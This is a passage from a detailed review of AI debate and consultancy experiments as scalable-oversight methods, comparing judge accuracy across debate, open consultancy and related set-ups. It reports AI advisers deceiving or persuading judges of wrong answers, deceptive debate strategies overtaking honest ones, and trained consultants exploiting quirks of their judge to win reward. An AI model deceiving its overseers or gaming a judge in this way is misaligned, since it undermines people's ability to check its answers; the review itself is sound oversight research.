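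When Reedi and colleagues tested debate strategies on new questions, those selected for persuasion did at least as well as those selected for truth, and their drop in performance from training questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller. In one run with the smallest model and only 10 questions, a strategy's persuasiveness rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy (r = 0.892), which agrees with what Khan and colleagues found. In an example run with 100 questions, strategies based on reason led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two. Persuasion and accuracy had risen together until then, and a longer run might show whether they continue to.

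*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a set-up based on Kenton and colleagues' experiment and varies the strength of both the judge and the debaters. Performance changed with model strength on QuALITY but stayed mostly flat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with short articles. Kenton and colleagues had noted that a judge may not need the article to answer a BoolQ question, which could be one reason for the difference.

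The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is closer to how people might use debate outside the laboratory. The GPT-4o debaters received reference sources and cited them to judges, who already had opinions about the pandemic. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics, a quarter of the 28-point gain that people made on QuALITY. The judges started only 3 points above Khan and colleagues' human baseline, so their higher starting accuracy can't explain most of the difference. Firm prior beliefs may have made these judges harder to persuade, or the cited evidence may have been less decisive than a line from a story. We can't tell from the experiment whether the judges would have done better by reading the sources themselves.

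The 2024 results therefore remain the main evidence comparing all three conditions (answering alone, judging a debate and reading the text), but the models tested are now well behind the best.

### Do the gains come from evidence or from argument?

When a judge can't see a story, debaters who quote it supply facts the judge lacks. The large gains on QuALITY could come entirely from these quotations rather than from the arguments. This matters because researchers hope debate will help judges assess reasoning they could not assess alone. If the benefit comes from supplying missing text, it should shrink or disappear once the judge has the same information as the debaters.

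Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo as the judge in three versions of debate. In one the debaters could only present quotations, in another they could only argue, and in the third they could do both, as in the main experiment. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent things more easily. It was far more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so adding the debaters' own arguments to the quotations made this judge less accurate on average. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find such debates more natural to read.

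Several other results suggest the same. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, snippets raised accuracy but arguments did not. Thirteen of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire from Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations. The model judges in that study did best after one or two rounds, before the debaters had much chance to answer each other's objections. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. On its easier questions, judges scored 82.5% with debate and 82.2% with double consultancy, which has no rebuttals.

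There is also evidence that the amount of text judges see does not determine their accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined, and over a whole session they revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates. Yet judges were 10 points less accurate in consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent has the chance to refute it and fails, so the judge needs less direct proof. A consultant's claims can't gain credibility this way because the consultant has no opponent.

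Despite this finding, the explanation could still be that debate delivers evidence to the judge. A dishonest consultant can quote at length but omit the line that settles the question, while an opponent has good reason to quote it. Competition may therefore improve the selection of evidence even if neither side's reasoning persuades the judge. The quotations-only debates fit this account, since two opponents with opposite aims still chose what the judge saw.

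Rebuttal may contribute more when questions are difficult. On the harder questions in the self-play study, the judge was 65.7% accurate with debate and 62.0% with double consultancy. Debate's lead was therefore 3.7 points, compared with almost none on the easier questions. Having a case for each answer still helped more than rebuttal did, raising accuracy by 5.3 points from the 56.7% the judge reached with a single consultant.

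Someone who must rule on a million pages of records would benefit greatly from a procedure that reliably finds the few lines that matter. Debate might do this, but so might a search tool that isn't arguing for an answer. To test whether judges benefit from the debaters' arguments or only from the evidence they select, an experiment could give one group of judges a debate and another group the same number of words from the story, chosen by a model that isn't assigned an answer to defend. If both groups were equally accurate, the benefit would come from the selected evidence rather than the arguments.

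The experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, fits the evidence account but can't confirm it. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life. Human judges improved after debate, while most of the commercial models, which answered well over 80% of the questions correctly without help, showed no significant change. The people had more facts to learn from the debaters than the models did. But people and models also differ in how they read arguments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing knowledge.

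## Is a single adviser who is wrong half the time a fair comparison?

Debate usually beats standard consultancy, in which a single adviser is wrong half the time, but nobody would choose such an adviser. Researchers who use the comparison treat it as a test of what happens when the judge has no reason to trust the adviser. Critics reply that a real supervisor can already ask a capable model what it thinks the answer is, and that the comparison leaves this option out.

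### Why experimenters use it

Kenton and colleagues use standard consultancy for its original purpose, which is to simulate the worst case of RLHF, where people's approval can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The adviser may be persuasive, but the side it argues for is no evidence of which answer is right, so a judge who scores well above 50% must be using the arguments or its own knowledge.

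*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed replacing the standard version with a stronger baseline. One of the researchers who had used the standard version defended it in the comments. In an assigned debate, the judge starts with no idea which of the two answers is right, and an adviser who is wrong half the time puts the judge in the same position. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing. A judge couldn't do that in an assigned debate, so the two scores would be hard to compare.

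The researcher also argued that it is easier to see what a method of supervision contributes when the adviser is equally likely to be right or wrong. A question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty. If the judge knows that the adviser is right 90% of the time, the adviser's answer alone reduces this to about 0.47 bits. Every method then has less than half as much uncertainty left to remove, so differences between methods are harder to detect.

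Sample size also matters. Michael and colleagues ran 96 consultancies with human experts. If those experts had been right 90% of the time, only about 10 sessions would have involved a wrong answer, too few to estimate how often judges catch wrong answers.

Standard consultancy is still not a sensible way to get answers. The researcher who defended it said so too, and described it as a way to compare how useful different kinds of supervision are.

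### What the comparison leaves out

A model in ordinary use picks its own answer, and on many questions it is usually right. Standard consultancy makes it argue for the wrong answer half the time, so its advice no longer reflects its ability to pick the correct one. If debate beats standard consultancy, a supervisor doesn't know whether it would also beat the same model's ordinary advice.

The score also depends heavily on how readily the judge agrees with the adviser. Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with their strongest consultants over 90% of the time. When the adviser is right only half the time, a judge that agrees 90% of the time can't score more than 60%, even if it is right every time it disagrees. A low consultancy score may therefore be due more to the judge's tendency to agree than to the adviser's deception.

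*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* addresses this problem by training the judge. Before training, the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. The researchers trained it on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right and it no longer favoured the consultant. This makes consultancy a stronger baseline, though the consultant still can't choose which answer to argue for.

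### Letting the adviser choose

In Roger's open consultancy, the adviser chooses. Developers train it in three steps:

1. The adviser picks one of two answers and writes a justification.
2. A judge who knows less than the adviser reads both and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.
3. The developers use that probability as the adviser's reward.

After training, a user asks the adviser to pick an answer and accepts that answer, so the judge is needed only in training. In standard consultancy, a judge has to decide every question.

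Roger argues that the reward removes much of the danger of letting an adviser choose which answer to argue for, even though the adviser may want to deceive its user. An adviser that maximises its reward picks the right answer whenever the judge finds the best case for it more convincing than the best case for the wrong answer, whatever else the adviser might prefer. If the best case for the wrong answer is more convincing, the adviser picks the wrong answer, while an adviser with a randomly assigned answer would leave the judge a 50% chance of being right. Roger replies that anyone who knew they were facing such a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

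Under some assumptions, open consultancy is even more accurate than debate. Suppose the judge scores arguments out of 100. Cases for the right answer average 52 and cases for the wrong answer average 50, but each score varies at random with a standard deviation of 20. In debate, the judge compares one case of each kind and picks the right answer only about 53% of the time. In open consultancy, an adviser that can't predict the random variation does best by always arguing for the right answer, since this earns 2 points more on average, and it is then right every time.

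An open consultant chooses which answer to defend, so it can also work on the problem first. Some mathematical statements can be settled only by a long calculation whose result is hard to guess. The consultant can do the calculation and then defend the result, but a debater with an assigned answer has little reason to start, because half the time the result would help the other side.

Akbir Khan, who led the experiments with persuasive debaters, disputed the assumption that an argument is equally convincing in debate and consultancy. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational, and on another occasion accept a proof that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge sees both proofs and has to choose between them, and each side can attack the other's reasoning. Khan also saw no guarantee that, in consultancy, the case for the truth is more convincing than the case against it.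 If it isn't, an adviser free to choose which side to argue could mislead its user every time.

A reply in the same discussion concedes that debate will probably work better than open consultancy for very capable AI systems, because the interaction between arguments often matters, but leaves open when that interaction starts to matter and for which tasks. Roger gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat both standard consultancy and debate on QuALITY, and a 50% probability that one that reasons before choosing would do so on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

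The researcher who defended the even odds thought open consultancy should be compared with a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer. A model trained to win debates would learn to choose the answer it expected to win with and defend it against the next most promising one. When open consultancy is compared with an assigned debate, only the consultant benefits from choosing its answer.

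### Open consultancy against open debate

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate, but without training the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the adviser and the debaters, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. For open consultancy, they reused earlier consultancies, keeping only those in which the adviser had been assigned the answer it gave when asked directly. For open debate, they reused earlier debates and labelled the debater defending the model's direct answer the protagonist. Its opponent always defended the other answer.

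The adviser chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions, where it had an article that the judge couldn't see. It chose correctly on 84% of closed questions, where both had the same text, and on 71% of multimodal questions, which included images that both could see.

In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not, so their accuracy was high when the adviser was right and low when it was wrong. Open debate narrowed this difference. Judges rejected many more of the protagonist's wrong choices, but also some right choices that they would have accepted from an adviser.

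On extractive tasks, judges did better overall with open consultancy. On closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, while weaker judges did worse with debate. Wrong choices were rare, which helps explain these results. When an adviser is right 88% of the time, right choices outnumber wrong ones by more than seven to one, so each point of accuracy that debate loses on the right choices must be offset by a gain of more than seven points on the wrong ones. The gain needed is just over five points if the adviser is right 84% of the time, and about two and a half at 71%. Debate can therefore be much better at exposing mistakes and still produce fewer correct verdicts overall.

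A supervisor who only wants the most correct answers should therefore count all verdicts equally. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, cases where the adviser is wrong deserve more weight, because a judge that accepts the adviser's mistakes teaches the model to repeat them. Kenton and colleagues consider rejecting those mistakes the most important thing for a weak judge to get right, and they see debate's advantage in these cases. They tested only one form of open debate, in which the opponent had to disagree even when the protagonist was right. They suggest letting both debaters choose their answers freely, so that they could agree.

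The experiment also shows why researchers can't calculate an open consultancy score by changing the proportion of wrong advisers in standard consultancy. Judges responded similarly to correct advisers in both versions, but wrong advisers misled them more often in open consultancy, where the adviser chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions the adviser gets wrong are harder than average. When experimenters assign wrong answers at random, most fall on easier questions, where judges are more likely to spot them. Standard consultancy has too many wrong advisers, but each is probably less likely to mislead the judge than one that chose the wrong answer itself.

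### How people respond to advice that is usually right

The judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were models. A trial published by Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that people can also defer to an AI adviser more than they realise. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to expand or end a programme. Each analysis involved four decisions, such as which measure of productivity to use, and each decision had two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case it could for that option. The participants did not know about the coin toss.

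Participants followed the agent's lean on 86% of these decisions, where chance would give 50%. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The agent's lean on the final recommendation moved it by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

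The random assignment resembles standard consultancy, but this trial measures deference rather than accuracy. Both options were reasonable, so a participant who followed the agent made no mistake, and the trial doesn't show how often the same experts would accept a wrong answer. It also had no debate condition, so it doesn't show whether an opposing agent would help them reject one.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied questions that have right answers. They wanted to know what happens when people think a model is usually right, which can't be tested with an adviser who is wrong half the time. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own, and they knew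 it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answers. Those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The arguments gave no overall advantage, but they improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues found the same kind of benefit in open debate, though here people read only one argument for each side and no rebuttals.

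The comparison with 75% matters because a person's judgement improves accuracy only if it does better than deferring to the adviser. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether an oversight method beats simply accepting the model's answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the equivalent figures are the adviser's own accuracy rates of 88%, 84% and 71%.

A second experiment, reported in the later conference version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. They read the model's written answers and could research them online, and half also received questions from the model to guide their research. This guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when those answers were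 wrong, so access to evidence was not enough to stop them from accepting a mistaken adviser's view.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had beaten both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people averaged 4.5 turns in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong ones, and accuracy was highest when they didn't talk to the model at all. People may have talked longer about questions they found hard. But the pattern also fits people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it would fail with a model that knew more than its judges about everything.

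### Hearing both sides without a debate

Reading both arguments seemed to help Recchia and colleagues' participants notice the model's mistakes. A debate also gives the judge a case for each answer, so part of its advantage over standard consultancy may have nothing to do with the debaters responding to each other. The self-play study separates these effects by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy:

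- *Single consultancy* is the standard form, but without questions from the judge.
- *Ensembled consultancy* uses two separate sessions, one for each answer. The judge never sees both cases together, and the experimenters average its verdicts.
- *Double consultancy* puts both cases in front of the judge at once.

Averaging corrects for a judge that agrees too easily, as long as the judge finds the case for the right answer a little more convincing. Suppose the judge gives the right answer an 80% chance after reading the case for it, and in a separate session gives the wrong answer a 70% chance after reading the case for that one. Under single consultancy, the judge agrees with the adviser each time, so it is right in only one of the two sessions. Under ensembled consultancy, the right answer gets 80% from one session and 30% from the other, which averages to 55%, so the judge picks it.

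On 433 QuALITY questions, averaged over models from different stages of training, the judge's accuracy was as follows:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A verdict on the case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Direct comparison of the two cases |
| Debate | 77% | Rebuttal, and training against an opponent |

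Debate leads single consultancy, the standard baseline, by 9 points, but double consultancy also leads that baseline by 7. Researchers who compared debate only with single consultancy would credit the exchange between the debaters with a gain that came mostly from having two cases to compare.

The remaining 2 points have two possible causes, because the models in double consultancy differ from the debaters in both what they see and how they were trained. Training rewarded the consultancy models for convincing a judge who read only one side, while it rewarded the debaters for convincing a judge who had also read an opponent's case. Since a second turn did not make debates more accurate, the training may matter more than the rebuttals.

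The researchers first trained the debaters, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to imitate earlier debates. Training them further to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training also made the consultants more persuasive, and the judge sided with them 50% of the time instead of 36%. But it did not make the judge more accurate in single, ensembled or double consultancy.

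By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in the first. The researchers also tested both kinds of model with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The debaters' success with GPT-4o correlated at 0.98 with their success with the judge used in training, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned partly to exploit quirks of the judge that rewarded them. An opponent may prevent this, since repetition and unsupported claims look weaker next to a case backed by evidence.

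An earlier round of the same project at New York University, which used Llama 2 and Mixtral models in single-turn debates, did not show this difference. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilful, but accuracy rose almost equally in double consultancy. Overall scores for debate and double consultancy were not significantly different (p = 0.38), though debate did beat ensembled consultancy (p < 0.01). Much of the gain therefore came from better arguments and from seeing two cases together, neither of which requires a debate.

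The later result is the stronger evidence for debate training, but it comes from one family of models, one judge and one reading task. In the single-turn version of the experiment, the judge's accuracy rose with the consultants' skill under single and ensembled consultancy, though not significantly. A larger experiment might show that training consultants also helps a little.

### Which comparison suits which question

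The choice of baseline depends on what a researcher wants to find out:

| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Does an opponent protect a judge from an adviser whose choice of answer carries no information? | Standard consultancy |
| Is the judge just agreeing with whoever speaks? | Ensembled consultancy |
| Does debate offer more than a case for each answer? | Double consultancy |
| Would a supervisor do better with debate than with a model's ordinary advice? | Open consultancy, and accepting the model's answer without judging it |
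| Does an opponent help the judge catch the model's own mistakes? | Open debate against open consultancy, with right and wrong choices scored separately |

For the last two questions, the model should choose its own answer, because its real errors may be harder to detect than those an experimenter assigns. Testing Roger's proposal would also require training the adviser to be convincing, which neither Kenton and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues did. Their versions are easier to run but probably weaker.

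Experimenters can keep the even odds and make their results more useful by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong advisers. An average of 70% could mean 70% with both, or 95% with right advisers and 45% with wrong ones. The first judge isn't swayed by which side the adviser takes, while the second accepts a wrong adviser's answer more than half the time.

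## Which judges become less accurate after a debate?

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, a supervisor can simply let the judge answer alone, which is more accurate for some judges. Researchers first saw debate reduce accuracy with GPT-4, which already knew most of the answers, so its own knowledge seemed to be the cause. Later experiments found that debate also made some weak judges less accurate and some of the strongest judges more accurate.

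### Early tests on standard benchmarks

In the ten-benchmark experiment by Khan and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself. Debate did better on only one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. GPT-4 could answer more than 70% of the questions on each benchmark without examples or debate, so debate could turn many right answers into wrong ones.

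The team tried debate on GPQA to see whether it would work better where GPT-4 knew less. GPT-4 scored below 40% on GPQA even with worked examples and written reasoning. The team gives no scores for these debates, only the impression that the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively and so did not help the judge.

In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Valentine, one of the co-authors, described the difficulty of having one model play both the debaters and the judge. If the model already answers well alone, the transcript mostly adds noise to its decision, and if it answers badly alone, it can't produce valid arguments as a debater either.

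Using debaters stronger than the judge doesn't always help, even though they may know things the judge doesn't. When Khan and colleagues had Claude 2 judge debates between GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU, it did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and noticed that trivial features of one side's case could mislead weaker judges. Their hidden-source debates fit this suspicion. Debate helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal, Claude 2.1 only slightly and GPT-3.5 not detectably, although none of these judges had read the story.

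In these early debates, models told to defend a wrong answer on a benchmark like MMLU often conceded or admitted the error in their own argument. This should have made the right answer easier for the judge to identify, so debaters that kept defending the wrong answer might have reduced the judge's accuracy more.

Valentine does not consider the results strong evidence, because the team spent only a few weeks on them and trained no models. In the comment, Valentine also proposes a better test, to be run once a much stronger successor to GPT-4 existed. The successor would debate in front of a GPT-4 judge, on tasks where it did far better than the judge when each worked alone. If the judge still gained nothing, Valentine would count that against debate.

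### Four judges and one debater

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this test, keeping the debaters the same and varying the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both assigned sides in three-round debates, choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The team drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and the judge chose between two answers to each question.

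On five of the tasks, the judge and the debaters saw the same text. These were MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, a set of school mathematics problems with solutions written as code, and the logic puzzles about Fae the cat. The results, pooled over the five tasks, depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
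| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

A sixth shared-information task included images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read, and the difference on that task was not significant (p = 0.11). On the three hidden-source tasks, every judge was more accurate with debate than when answering directly, except Gemma 7B, which was about equally accurate either way.

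Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. They also give little weight to Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss of accuracy, because it was judging copies of itself rather than a stronger system. They regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, and conclude that debate helped these two slightly or not at all.

That is a reasonable way to choose the cases most like future supervision, but it leaves only one modest gain as evidence for debate. A strict correction for testing four judges would raise the p-value for that gain from 0.037 to about 0.15. Choosing cases this way also excludes capable judges whose debaters know no more than they do, a situation that supervisors may well meet in practice.

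Gemini 1.5 Pro was still the most accurate of the four judges after a debate, though it was less accurate than when it answered directly. A supervisor who had to use debate would choose it over GPT-3.5, even though debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that training may explain part of the problem. Developers choose training methods partly by how well models score on benchmarks, which ask for answers directly, as users mostly do. Models probably get much less practice at deciding between two opposing advocates. Many judges favoured whichever answer appeared in a particular position, and this bias was stronger in debates than in the other arrangements, as one would expect if the debate format were unfamiliar.

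If this is right, fine-tuning judges on debates should reduce the losses. The self-play study trained its judge on human verdicts, but only for QuALITY, where the judge can't work out the answer alone. Its results therefore don't show whether such training would stop a capable judge from abandoning right answers.

### Five commercial models before and after

Carro and colleagues (extended paper, October 2026) used a before-and-after design, which makes it possible to count how many answers changed in each direction.

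They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten scientific or technological topics. One statement in each pair was true and the other was false but plausible. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government funded research into such flights and then gave up because they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, each defending one statement, with a limit of 100 words per turn. The judges read each debate in both orders.

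The table covers the five commercial judges that received no instructions about what to believe. The counts were calculated from the published percentages, and the p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Judge | Before | After | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 | .044 |
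| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 | .16 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both started at about 85% accuracy but finished more than 11 points apart. Claude Sonnet 4 had a correction rate of 18% and a harm rate of 10.5%, which put its break-even point at 63%, well below its starting accuracy, so debate made it less accurate. GPT-5.2 had a correction rate of 43% and a harm rate of 1.2%, which put its break-even point at 97%, well above its starting accuracy, so debate made it more accurate. This difference could not have been predicted from the judges' direct answers alone.

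Claude Sonnet 4's loss in accuracy is not significant at the 5% level, and GPT-5.2's gain is barely significant. Each judge's roughly 190 judgements also come from only about 100 questions, each presented in two orders, so they contain less information than judgements on 190 separate questions would.

The debate may not have caused all of Claude Sonnet 4's changes, either. The experiment had no control group of judges that answered twice with nothing to read in between, and in the repeated-question test described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo changed 11.6% of its right answers without any debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). It seems to have given up right answers easily whether or not an opponent contradicted the adviser.

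The GPT-4o result, which showed no overall benefit from debate, is relevant to the test that Valentine proposed because a GPT-4-generation model judged much stronger debaters. But Carro and colleagues didn't measure how well Claude Opus 4.5 answers these questions alone, and GPT-4o made only 27 errors for the debates to correct. A proper test would need questions that the debaters can usually answer and the judge usually can't.

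### Small models and the order of arguments

Carro and colleagues also tried three small open-weight models, and all three lost accuracy. Gemma-3-4B fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < .01). Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, but neither drop was significant after correction.

Much of the loss in accuracy came from the order in which the judges read the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Both models chose the first argument in about 70% of debates. A judge that always chose the first argument would score exactly 50% across the two orders, however capable it was and even if neither debater misled it. Kenton and colleagues found that position bias grew stronger in debates, which suggests that it may also have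 made Gemma 7B less accurate.

If the researchers had always put the true statement's case first, Llama would have appeared to gain 9 points from debate instead of losing almost 12. Gemma would still have lost nearly 5 points, so order does not fully explain its decline. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant preference for either position in the version of the experiment that Carro and colleagues used to compare it with the small models.

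Gemma's stated confidence averaged above 93% in every version of the experiment, including those in which most of its verdicts were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell by only 1.4 points while its accuracy fell by 6.3. A supervisor who kept only these judges' high-confidence verdicts would have removed few of the mistakes.

### Judges told to hold a false belief

The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they rarely started out wrong. To study how debate affects mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief about the topic into the judge's instructions. They instructed one version of a judge to believe that people have built supersonic aircraft, and another to believe that nobody has built a reliable one. Each belief makes one of the two specific statements about American policy look more plausible.

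The instructions worked. Judges with true beliefs began with very high accuracy, and judges with false beliefs began with very low accuracy. The debates then had different effects on the two groups:

| Judge | True belief: before and after | False belief: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
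| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, debate moved both groups further towards what their instructions had told them to believe. This is hard to see in the average accuracy, which fell by only 1.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 because one group gained 2 points and the other lost 5.

The structure of the debates may explain these opposite shifts. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from the general belief behind its statement. Before the debate, a judge instructed to doubt that supersonic aircraft exist might still remember the American ban and choose correctly. It then reads an argument from a debater who shares its false premise that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This argument connects the judge's assigned belief to the false statement and gives the judge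 a reason to make its answers consistent. For a judge with the true belief, the honest debater connects that belief to the true statement in the same way. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

Consultancy had the reverse effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the judge's belief was true, and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. Carro and colleagues think the judge was deferring to the adviser regardless of what the judge itself believed, which pulls both figures towards 50%. In a debate, the two advisers disagree, so the judge can't defer to both, and its existing belief can decide its answer.

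These results also show that a judge with low starting accuracy doesn't necessarily gain from debate. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief started with 172 wrong answers and 26 right ones. After the debate, it had corrected 13 of the wrong answers and abandoned 23 of the right ones. At those rates, the break-even point is about 8%, which is below its starting accuracy of 13%.

Neither shift for Claude Sonnet 4 was significant in this run, but the direction was the same in seven further sets of judgements, most of them by Claude Sonnet 4 and the others by a mixture of models. Four of the 14 shifts in those sets remained significant after correction. The shifts for GPT-5.2 were much larger, and each had p < .001 before correction. Of the commercial models, GPT-5.2 gained most from debate when it had no assigned belief and lost most when it had a false one. The pattern isn't universal, since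 debate corrected many of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors even when their instructions contained a false belief.

To give the judge a belief, the experiment instructed it to answer from a certain perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues point out that some of the results may reflect how a model balanced these two instructions rather than what persuaded it.

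### People with beliefs of their own

The human judges in the same experiment used their own beliefs, with no instructions about what to believe. Carro and colleagues asked 92 people for their general view of a topic and kept the numbers of people with true and false views roughly equal. Each person then judged one debate. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with true beliefs and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with false beliefs. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own, but the overall rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was (p = .028).

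Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further into their false beliefs, but it didn't do this to people. People with false beliefs corrected 13 of their 36 errors, while Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 13 of 172. After the debate, these people still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one.

The individual changes of answer make it unlikely that random guessing accounts for about half of the overall rise, though in principle it could. If everyone had guessed afresh after the debate, they would have abandoned about 19 of their 38 right answers, but they abandoned only four. Even if all four were random switches, switching at the same rate would have corrected about six of their 54 errors, for a net gain of roughly 2 of the 16 points. They corrected 19. The consultancy group looked much more like people guessing, abandoning 18 of 41 right answers and correcting 16 of 39 errors.

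*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provides a harder test, because many people already had firm opinions about COVID-19. The researchers chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. These participants judged 448 debates about 121 scientific claims and could question the GPT-4o debaters during each of the three rounds. The published percentages imply that the judges corrected 74 of 165 errors and abandoned 43 of 283 right answers. The harm rate was 13% for people with mainstream views and 17% for sceptics, so neither group was especially easy to mislead.

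An opponent seems to have protected these judges. In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of the judges still had the right answer at the end. A debater argued for the wrong answer in every debate, but judges who began with the right answer kept it 85% of the time.

The researchers also divided the judgements by the judge's initial confidence. Debate corrected 62% of errors when judges rated their confidence at 40% or less, compared with 33% when they rated it above 70%. The harm rates were nearly the same, at 12% and 13%. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people with low initial confidence also gained slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

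The two experiments used different topics, debaters and participants, but the rates give similar break-even points:

| Experiment | Accuracy before debate | Correction rate | Harm rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known science and technology | 41% | 35% | 11% | 77% |
| COVID-19 claims | 63% | 45% | 15% | 75% |

Both groups began below their break-even point. If people with these rates had begun at 85% accuracy, as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did, debate would have lowered their accuracy by about 4 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second. People in the first experiment and Claude Sonnet 4 both abandoned 10.5% of their right answers. Debate still made the people more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, because the people had many more errors to correct and corrected a larger share of them.

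This calculation doesn't predict what would happen to human experts. They probably have better reasons for their right answers and would give them up less often, and a harm rate based on four people out of 38 is very uncertain. But neither experiment included people who could already answer most of the questions, so the evidence that debate helps human judges comes from people with the most room to improve. Having virologists judge the COVID-19 claims, for example, would help show whether debate also helps experts.

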